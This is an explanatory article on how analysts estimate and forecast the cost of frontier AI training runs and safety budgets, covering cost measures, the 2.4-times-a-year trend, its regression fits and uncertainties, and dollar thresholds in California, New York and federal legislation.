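# Forecasting the cost of frontier AI training runs and safety budgets from trend data

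## What a training cost and a safety budget are

A forecast of AI training costs extends the growth of past costs to estimate what developers will spend on computing for their largest future models. Developers seldom publish what a model cost them, so outside analysts estimate past costs from technical papers, hardware prices and press reports. The most detailed set of estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, and Stanford University. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, and found that the cost of a training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Some analysts try to forecast spending on AI safety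 the same way, but with much less data.

### What a training run uses up

Training a large language model sets its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on. Chips pass text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Analysts count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Legislation repeatedly uses the figure 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion operations.

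The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Developers usually train smaller trial versions beforehand, and some attempts fail.

Most of the money for the final run goes into hardware. A developer links thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or Google's TPUs, and runs them for weeks or months. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the chips made up an average of 44 percent of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. Chip use is measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 10,000 chips running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours.

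Staff account for little of the cost of the final training run but much of the cost of the work leading up to it. OpenAI's list of contributors grew from 25 people for GPT-3 in 2020 to 284 for GPT-4 in March 2023. For the four models where Cottier and colleagues estimated pay, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost. Without company shares, which form a large part of pay at these firms, the range drops to 19 to 33 percent.

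### Four costs of one model

One paper gives two defensible figures for the cost of GPT-4, $40 million and $800 million, which differ because they count different things.

The smaller one is the amortized cost. The developer still owns the chips after a run and can train the next model on them, so this method counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of that value. GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million is about a twentieth of the hardware's purchase price.

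That $800 million purchase price is the acquisition cost, the up-front cost of all the chips, servers and networking used to train the model. A newcomer would have to raise that much capital before training anything.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the chip from a cloud provider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) used this method to estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high as amortized costs on average, and Cottier and colleagues expect them to overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

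Full development cost adds experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), evaluation and staff to the cost of the final run. Counted this way, GPT-4's amortized hardware alone cost about $90 million. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the full cost in the four models, which would put GPT-4's total at very roughly $140 million to $190 million.

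| Measure | What it counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Cloud rental price | Chip-hours of the final run at a cloud provider's rates | $78 million |
| Full development cost | Amortized hardware for experiments and final run, energy, staff | $90 million for hardware alone |
| Acquisition cost | Purchase of all the hardware on which the model trained | $800 million |

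The choice of measure can even change which of two models cost more. At cloud prices, Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out nine months after GPT-4, cost $191 million by Stanford HAI's estimate, well over twice as much as GPT-4. Its amortized cost was $30 million, less than GPT-4's. Much of the gap comes from Google's chips: Cottier and colleagues put the cost of a TPU to Google at around $5,000, while an Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. A meaningful trend therefore has to use the same measure at every point. Comparing GPT-4's amortized cost with Gemini's cloud price would show costs rising almost fivefold in nine months, while comparing GPT-4's cloud price with Gemini's amortized cost would show them falling by more than half.

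### Growth factors and logarithmic scales

Training costs grow by multiplication, so analysts describe them with a growth factor, the number by which the cost multiplies each year. With a starting cost C₀ and a growth factor g, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Starting from GPT-4's $40 million and multiplying by 2.4 every year gives $96 million, then $230 million, $553 million and $1.33 billion. The yearly increase grows from $56 million to $774 million, so on a chart with a linear scale the curve looks flat on the left and nearly vertical on the right, and the early models' costs sit too close to zero to read.

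Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. The logarithm of 2.4 is 0.38, and the logarithms of the values above are 7.60, 7.98, 8.36, 8.74 and 9.12, each 0.38 higher than the one before. A logarithmic axis likewise gives the step from $1 million to $10 million the same height as the step from $100 million to $1 billion. Each step is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so growing 2.4 times a year is the same as growing 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a quantity doubles roughly every nine months and rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years.

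The billion-dollar forecast comes entirely from extrapolating a cost of $40 million in March 2023 at a growth rate of 2.4 times per year. The start of 2027 is about 3.8 years later, and $40 million multiplied by 2.4 to the power of 3.8 is $1.1 billion.

### What counts as a safety budget

A safety budget is money, staff or computing that an organization, such as a developer, charitable funder or government, sets aside to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. These budgets can overlap, for instance when a funder's grant pays salaries at an institute that reports the same sum as its own spending.

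The three units are hard to convert into one another. Dollars are easy to add up, but the total depends on what each organisation books as safety. A headcount doesn't show how much of their time people give. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the staff behind AI models, they assumed that a listed contributor typically gave about a fifth of a full working week, with anything from 5 to 80 percent plausible. A count of names on safety papers would need a similar correction. Pay is uncertain too. The same study put the yearly cost of one full-time researcher or engineer between $210,000 and $690,000, so a safety team of 100 could cost anywhere from $21 million to $69 million a year.

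A developer can state the computing in its safety budget as a number of chip-hours or as a share of all the chips it runs. As the developer grows, a fixed share provides more computing, while a fixed dollar sum pays for a shrinking part of the developer's work. Converting chip-hours to dollars introduces the same ambiguity as in training costs, because the same allocation comes to about twice as much at cloud prices as at amortized cost.

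A developer's safety budget also overlaps with its full development cost, because both include evaluating models for dangerous abilities. Adding the two counts those evaluations twice.

### Who uses the forecasts

Investors care mainly about acquisition cost, since someone has to pay for the hardware before a model earns anything. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the cost study, names investment as a possible bottleneck, because developers cannot buy enough hardware to stay on the trend if investors doubt that the returns will justify the spending.

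For governments, the electricity can matter more than the dollars. Energy is a small part of the cost of a run, but the power has to be available in one place at one time. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Gemini Ultra required 35 megawatts of power capacity and that such requirements grow 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a training run would need one gigawatt in 2028. Governments also plan their own computing facilities. According to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), a House committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to advance a bill for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The planners of any such facility have to decide how close to the frontier it should be and estimate what that will cost by the time it opens.

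Funders of safety work also worry that a fixed grant will cover a shrinking share of the cost of a frontier training run. A grant of $10 million equals a quarter of GPT-4's amortized cost. If costs kept to the trend for four years, it would equal less than one percent of the cost of the largest run. The grant would still buy more computing than before, because chips improve, but research that needs frontier-size models would become unaffordable.

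### Dollar thresholds in legislation

Lawmakers have used training costs to decide which developers a law should cover. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 originally applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations or with similar capabilities. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, an amendment replaced the capability test with a requirement that the computation also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The later text, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set a separate threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning an already covered model and tied the dollar amounts to California's consumer price index from 2026.

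A supporters' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presented the $100 million threshold as a way to cover only an extremely small set of developers. How small the set would have stayed depends on two opposing trends. Spending on the largest runs was more than doubling every year while the threshold rose only with consumer prices, so more developers would have reached it. But a fixed amount of computation also gets cheaper. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of improvement in chips at which a run that costs $100 million one year costs about $72 million the next. Since the bill covered a model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and the cost threshold, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations a few years later and still not be covered because the run cost too little.

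Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for a different reason. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to regulating by cost and computation at all, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act went through three versions. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) adopted the test of 10^26 operations and $100 million at cloud prices, and covered developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on such models. Models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, counted regardless of cost, but the act applied to a developer only if at least one of its covered models had cost more than $5 million. Developers would have had to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, which would have given that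 office figures that analysts have to estimate. Fines could reach 5 percent of total compute cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

Print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, narrowed the definition of compute cost to the final training run, valued at published cloud prices, and counted a distilled model only if it cost more than $5 million. It dropped the yearly report and capped the fines at $10 million and $30 million. Those caps match the earlier percentages for a developer with $200 million of compute cost. Above that level, fines set by those percentages would have kept rising with the trend.

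Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which now includes fine-tuning, and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also share the running costs of the state office that oversees them, which amounts to a small safety budget set by the office's expenses. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date and notes that California's newer law, in force since January 2026, has the same revenue test. Companies already calculate their revenue, whereas the compute cost of a run depends on which cloud prices are averaged.

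Spending has since returned in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as referred to committee on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, with stricter duties above $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending would count regardless of how a company accounts for it, so a chip purchase would seem to enter at its full price, closer to acquisition cost than to amortized cost. A Commerce Department official would review these amounts at least every two years and could raise them. The official would have to consider how the cost of training had changed, so the trend would feed directly into the law. The review might come late, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure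 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though part of that presumably went to serving customers and would not count. The bill's definition of development spending also includes security and evaluation, so a developer could meet the reporting test without stating how much of the total went to safety.

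## How the cost of a past training run is estimated

Almost every point on the cost trend is calculated rather than reported, because developers usually disclose a run's chip-hours, if they disclose anything. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, but no dollar cost for either. Company accounts are not detailed enough to supply the missing costs. Anthropic's IPO filing reports $8.9 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

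Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of each training run from its parts. They collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 kinds of chip between 2015 and 2023, and combined them with whatever the developer had published about the run.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with the price of one chip. A chip needs a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory and links to the other chips, so Cottier and colleagues multiply its price by a chip-to-server factor. They get this factor by dividing the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight times the price of the single chip. It comes to 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, and they use the average, 1.64, for everything else. The network between servers takes about 19 percent of the cost of a whole cluster in Nvidia's reference design for its H100 chips, which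 means multiplying by 1/(1 − 0.19), or 1.23:

Acquisition cost per chip = chip price × chip-to-server factor × server-to-cluster factor

Next comes depreciation. The 28 percent of its value that hardware loses in a year corresponds to 0.14 orders of magnitude, the rate at which the price-performance of GPUs has improved: an old chip is worth less once a new one does more computing for the same money. If training begins *a* years after the hardware became available, then

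Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × a)

Cottier and colleagues count a GPU's depreciation from 90 days after the chip went on sale, to allow for delivery. If the training start date is unpublished, they estimate it by taking the model's publication date and subtracting the length of the run and another 60 days for evaluation and writing the paper.

The run is then charged for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Over *T* years they lose a share of 1 − 10^(−0.14T), but using that expression requires both the number of chips and the length of the run. Chip-hours are easier to find, so the study uses a straight-line approximation:

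Amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. For a run lasting a full year, the approximation gives a loss of 32 percent, while the exact figure is 28 percent. Most runs are far shorter, with a median of about 33 days, so the difference hardly matters.

Electricity is added separately:

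Energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × facility overhead × chip-hours

Rated power includes the chip's share of the server's power. The study assumes that GPUs draw 75 percent of their rated power on average and TPUs 43 percent. The facility overhead factor for cooling and power distribution is 1.1 for the largest data center operators and 1.25 for others.

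None of this pays for the time when chips stand idle between runs, or for the building. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center. A cloud provider has to recover all those costs and make a profit, which helps explain why estimates from rental prices come out higher. Their formula is much shorter:

Cloud cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

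Choosing the price is the difficult part. According to *MosaicBERT* (2023), an hour on an A100 in mid-2023 cost from $1.10 at Lambda Labs to $5.00 at Google Cloud, partly because some versions had more memory. Cottier and colleagues look for a price from the developer's likely provider around the date of the run. By default they use the rate for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers were often well below public list prices.

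### Checking the method on BLOOM and OPT

Developers have published both the computing used and its cost for very few models. BigScience, an international research collaboration, did so for BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model it released in 2022. Training took 1,161,261 A100-hours and began about a year and a half after A100 chips became available.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 with its share of server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
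| Value when training began | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.5) | $18,900 |
| Chip-hours converted to chip-years | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 132.6 |
| Value used up by the run | $18,900 × 132.6 × 0.322 | $807,000 |

Electricity would add only about $63,000, if each A100 and its share of the server were rated at roughly 0.73 kilowatts and power cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total would then be $870,000, which may be why Cottier and colleagues give BLOOM's amortized cost as $0.8 million in one sentence and $900,000 in another. The price of the chip matters more. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic budgets, puts an A100 at $19,000, which raises the hardware cost to just over $1 million.

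The cloud estimate for the same run is $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour. To check which estimate is closer, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the project's €3 million grant by the final run's 37 percent share of the project's energy use, which gave about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate is a third lower than that, and the cloud estimate is two-thirds higher.

No one was billed the $1.2 million, however. France's national computing agency granted BigScience time on a public supercomputer, according to the acknowledgments in *BLOOM* (2022). Hugging Face, which hosts the model, contributed more computing for development and the smaller versions. The team planned the model around a fixed allowance of one million A100-hours, described in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). BLOOM's web page values the computing for the whole project at $2 million to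 $5 million in cloud prices. Thirty-seven percent of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million, a range that includes the amortized estimate and ends just below the cloud estimate.

The amortized method was less accurate for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The training logbook gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was 25 percent too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65 percent too low.

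But the logbook's hourly rate looks like a rental price. *LLaMA* (2023), a later paper from Meta, assumes that OPT-175B trained on 992 A100s, so $2,500 an hour is $2.52 per chip, almost exactly the $2.50 that *MosaicBERT* uses as a mid-range rental price for an A100 in 2023. If Meta's engineers valued their cluster at what it would cost to rent, most of the 65 percent comes from counting the cost in two different ways. Cottier and colleagues don't settle whether their hardware cost is too low or the logbook's round number is too high. The method has been compared with two models that cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did, and neither comparison used an actual hardware bill.

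### When the chip-hours are missing

For many models, even the chip-hours have to be estimated. Epoch AI, whose database supplies much of the information behind the trend, prefers to start by counting operations. For a language model, the count is approximately

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token when text passes forward through the model, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations again. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. The operations are converted to chip-hours by dividing by the speed of the chip:

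Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. For large runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both the size of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the chip-hours used to train it, so it can be used to test this method. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Nvidia H800 chips it trained on have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, pre-training would take 1.8 to 3.1 million chip-hours. The reported figure is 2.66 million, which is within that range.

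The method works here, but a different analyst could have obtained quite a different number. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800s reach only 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed, because these chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. That would give 2.6 to 6.2 million chip-hours at the same peak speed. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is higher, so which peak speed to divide by is debatable.

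If the developer has disclosed neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models where both are available, then uses them to estimate the compute needed to produce the model's scores. For GPT-4, it relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

Epoch AI labels these estimates by their uncertainty. It is 90 percent confident that a "Confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

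### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million counted

The DeepSeek report also contains a rare cost figure from the developer, $5.576 million. The company multiplied 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all the hours went into the main training stage. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and the later training that turned it into a usable assistant took 5,000. The report says explicitly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

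This makes the $5.6 million a cloud-price estimate of the final run, even though DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is Stanford HAI's $78 million. Buying the cluster would have cost far more than $5.6 million. *$100K or 100 Days* prices an H100 at $30,000. If an H800 cost the same, 2,048 of them would cost about $124 million after applying the standard factors for servers and networking. On the same assumption, and if the chips were one year old when the run started, the amortized cost of the run would be about $4.5 million before electricity.

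*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some observers doubted DeepSeek's numbers when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower performance, had needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, 11 times as many. Almost all of that difference comes from the number of operations. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times DeepSeek's total.

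*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently calculated that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.5 million chip-hours to train, close to the reported number, but would cost only $2.9 million. This cost is lower than DeepSeek's mainly because the paper prices an hour at about $1.16 instead of $2. DeepSeek's count of hours is therefore firmer than its dollar figure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of how training efforts are often reduced to one dollar amount, and instead reports the elapsed time of its own run. At $2 per H100-hour, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would have cost $2.75 million.

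### Google's chips

Google developed its TPUs for its own use and for rent through its cloud, so there was no purchase price to put into the formula. Cottier and colleagues bracketed the cost instead, scaling from Nvidia's chips:

TPU cost = GPU cost × (TPU performance ÷ GPU performance) × date adjustment

The low estimate for the cost of a TPU v4, Google's 2021 chip, starts from the $8,665 it costs to manufacture an H100 together with its share of the cluster. That figure is multiplied by 0.28, because the TPU v4 has 28 percent of an H100's performance, and by a date adjustment of 1.48, because the same performance used to cost more. Removing the server's share leaves $2,203 for the chip. This excludes Google's research costs and the expense of designing the chip with its partner Broadcom. The high estimate, $12,119, is what an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have sold for, including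 Nvidia's markup. The central estimate is the geometric mean of the two (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale), which is $5,176. The high estimate is 5.5 times the low one.

Actual sale prices may eventually replace this guesswork. Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, but the company gave no prices. According to a secondhand report on the Russian trade site ServerNews, *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*, Anthropic is buying about 400,000 seventh-generation TPUs in racks for roughly $10 billion. That would be about $25,000 per TPU, but this is a much newer chip, and the price includes the rack and the sellers' profit. Google's own cost per TPU could be much lower.

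### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Cottier and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these uncertainties by repeatedly recalculating the cost with each input drawn at random from a plausible range. The 90 percent range is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. That gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, estimated at $30 million. Purchase costs are more certain, within a factor of two for GPUs, because they do not depend on the length of the run.

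Even the range for GPT-4 may be too narrow, because the simulation treats chip-hours as accurate within a factor of 3. That is reasonable for a model with a detailed technical paper, but Epoch AI itself describes the GPT-4 compute estimate as speculative.

Even a large error in the cost estimates does not affect the estimated growth rate if it changes every estimate by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, such an error shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Epoch AI now takes 15 percent off its estimates of cluster costs because large buyers negotiate discounts. Applying that discount to every purchase-cost estimate in the study would lower them all without changing their growth rate.

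When Cottier and colleagues lowered the assumed rate of depreciation from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, estimated costs fell by 15 percent on average. When they raised it to 0.18, costs rose by 10 percent. Growth in costs did not change significantly in either test. The effect on costs is small partly because faster depreciation makes the chips worth less when training starts but also makes them lose a larger share of that value during the run. Shifting the assumed dates of purchase and training changed costs by 10 percent or less and did not affect growth.

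An error that grows or shrinks over the years changes the slope of the trend line. If the ratio of estimated to true cost changes by a factor of *k* over *T* years, the estimated yearly growth factor is off by a factor of roughly k^(1/T). Changing discounts could cause such an error. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* relays a report that OpenAI got 30 percent lower prices from Nvidia because TPUs offered an alternative. If frontier developers' discounts had grown steadily from nothing to 30 percent over eight years, costs that seemed to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year would really have grown by a factor of about 2.3.

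Falling disclosure could have a larger effect in the other direction. If analysts estimated chip-hours correctly for the early models but missed a growing share for newer ones, reaching half by the end of the same eight years, true cost growth would be about 2.6 times a year. This growing error would be hard to detect because the models with the least published information are often the most expensive.

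The study's cost estimates for Google's chips may be another source of error. It estimates that a TPU cost Google between $5,000 and $5,500 in every generation from 2015 to 2021, while the Nvidia chips used for comparison rose from $5,000 for the K80 in 2014 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. If TPU costs rose in a similar way, the study underestimates both the cost of later Google models and the growth rate. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the fitted growth to about 3 times a year, but it also removes nearly half the sample, so the change could come from the different selection of models.

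Random errors mostly make the points scatter more widely around the line. They matter more for the billion-dollar forecast, because it starts from GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 cost twice the estimate, the forecast would reach a billion dollars about nine months sooner.

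## Fitting the growth rate

The growth factor of 2.4 a year is the result of a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date. For each model *i*, the equation is

log₁₀(costᵢ) = a + b × dateᵢ + errorᵢ

Cost is in constant dollars and date is in years. The intercept *a* sets the height of the line. The slope *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so cost grows by a factor of 10^b each year. The error term is the vertical distance between a model and the line. It includes everything other than the date that affects the estimated cost, such as the developer's budget, the choice of chips, and any mistake in the estimate. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because the errors are on a log scale, a model that cost ten times what the line predicts is as far from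 the line as one that cost a tenth.

Cottier and colleagues fitted this equation to models published between October 2015 and December 2023, using several measures of cost.

| Cost measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | R-squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.58 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 0.77 | 22 |
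| Cloud rental price | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 0.66 | 36 |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | – | 40 |

The slope in the top row is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.47. Growth without TPUs is listed as 2.9 times a year in the paper's text and 3.0 in its table, because the slope without TPUs is 0.47, or a factor of 2.95. The difference in growth between amortized and cloud costs was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the increase in the growth rate after removing the TPU models was (p < 0.01).

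R-squared is the share of the variation in log cost that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.58, so the date accounts for a little over half of the variation, and the rest is differences between models of the same period. For example, OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, two systems that played video games, came out within seven weeks of each other in late 2019. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaStar cost $100,000 to train and OpenAI Five cost $4 million, although AlphaStar used more computation.

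The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the slope. The range in which a single new model should fall is much wider. The usual formula for the interval assumes that the errors are independent of one another. This is doubtful because 19 of the 41 costs depend on the same method of estimating what a TPU cost Google, and a mistake in that method would affect all 19.

The first version of the study, from mid-2024, covered up to 45 models. It found the same growth of 2.4 times a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This interval is wider than the later version's mainly because it uses a higher confidence level.

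### Choosing the frontier models

The regression depends heavily on which models it includes. Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable models. Of these, 276 fell within the period and had an estimate of training compute, and 41 met the top-ten rule for frontier models.

This rule raises the threshold as the frontier advances, so the many small models published every year don't pull the trend line down. But it ranks models by computation rather than cost, and a model can qualify with a tiny budget. Epoch AI's cost list, now extended to July 2025, includes PolyNet, a 2016 image classifier that cost about $600 to train.

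The fitted line tracks the cost of a typical model in the top ten, which is far below the cost of the most expensive one. A line fitted to the costs on Epoch AI's list up to the end of 2023 gives about $2 million for March 2023, while GPT-4, released that month, cost an estimated $40 million. The billion-dollar forecast starts from GPT-4, so it assumes that the cost of the most expensive model grows at the same rate as the cost of a typical frontier model.

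Cottier and colleagues ran tests that offer some support for that assumption. They repeated the fit with the top 3, top 5 and top 20 models and found similar growth each time. They also tried three other ways of selecting frontier models. Two gave similar results, but the third, which picked the models furthest above the historical trend in compute, left out many of the early models and gave a flatter cost trend. They prefer ranking because adding small models to the database can shift a trend line or a percentile but can't change which models make the top ten.

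The same problem had appeared on a larger scale in an earlier report, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It found that costs grew by a factor of 3.2 a year (0.51 orders of magnitude) across 124 systems published from 2009 to 2022, but only 1.6 a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) for 25 "large-scale" systems, which had used unusually large amounts of computation for their time. The report attributes most of the gap to early outliers such as DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose high costs flatten the trend. It adds that the slower rate couldn't last, because ordinary systems would soon have cost more than the large ones.

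No selection rule can include models that analysts know too little about. The current list has no OpenAI models after GPT-4 and no Anthropic models. It also has no entries between August 2024 and July 2025, and only one after that gap, xAI's Grok 4, at $500 million.

### 2.4 or 3.5 times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training costs at a factor of 3.5 per year. At that rate, costs starting from GPT-4's $40 million would pass $1 billion in October 2025, more than a year earlier than in the original forecast.

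The growth rate of 3.5 times a year is given without a period, set of models, cost measure or uncertainty interval. It appears after a figure for training compute, which has grown 5 times a year since 2020 for language models in the top five. The rate of 2.4 times a year covers all kinds of models since late 2015. A different cost measure is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two cost growth rates, since amortized, cloud and acquisition costs all grew at nearly the same rate in the 2024 study.

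The fits below show how the choice of period and models affects the estimated growth rate. They are ordinary least-squares fits to Epoch AI's list of costs, using costs rounded to one significant figure. The resulting growth rates are not Epoch AI's own.

| Models included | Period | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2016 to December 2023 | 51 | 2.4 times |
| All | September 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.7 times |
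| Language models | September 2016 to July 2025 | 44 | 3.3 times |
| Language models | January 2020 to July 2025 | 33 | 4.0 times |

With the same equation and cost estimates, growth ranges from 2.4 to 4.0 times a year. The 90 percent interval for the last row runs from about 3.1 to 5.2, which includes 3.5 and excludes 2.4. One doubtful entry raises the estimate in that row. The list puts the cost of LUKE, a language model from 2020, at $4,000, which would mean its developers got about 30 times as much computation per dollar as OpenAI did for GPT-3 the same year. Without LUKE, growth is 3.7 times a year.

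So 3.5 times a year is about the rate one would expect for recent language models, if that is what the figure describes. Game-playing systems account for much of the difference. They were the most expensive models of the late 2010s, so including them raises the start of the fitted line and lowers the growth rate. From OpenAI Five in December 2019 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the cost of a run grew from $4 million to $500 million, or 2.4 times a year. Starting five months later with GPT-3, which cost $2 million, gives almost 3 times a year.

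Epoch AI's page for the list has a similar mismatch. Its title, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), corresponds to growth of 2.8 times a year, but the text gives 2.4 times. The higher rate fits the full list better, while the lower rate fits the models up to 2023 better.

A forecaster estimating the cost of the next large language model has good reason to prefer the faster rate, since Go programs are not expected to set the next cost record. But that rate is based on fewer models over a shorter period, and its starting year, 2020, falls just after OpenAI Five.

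### Compute growth divided by price-performance growth

There is another way to calculate the growth in cost, which needs no cost estimates for individual models. The Epoch AI report of 2023 calculated the cost of a run from its computation:

Cost = training FLOP ÷ (price-performance × utilization × hardware lifetime)

Price-performance is the chip's peak speed per dollar of its purchase price, and the lifetime is how long the developer uses the chip before replacing it. The report assumed a utilization of 35 percent and a lifetime of two years for every system. If both stay constant, they drop out of the growth rate:

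Growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

According to Epoch AI, compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing compute growth by growth in performance per dollar gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year, close to the published 3.5. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for compute growth is 4 to 6 times a year, which implies cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times, so even the low end is above 2.4.

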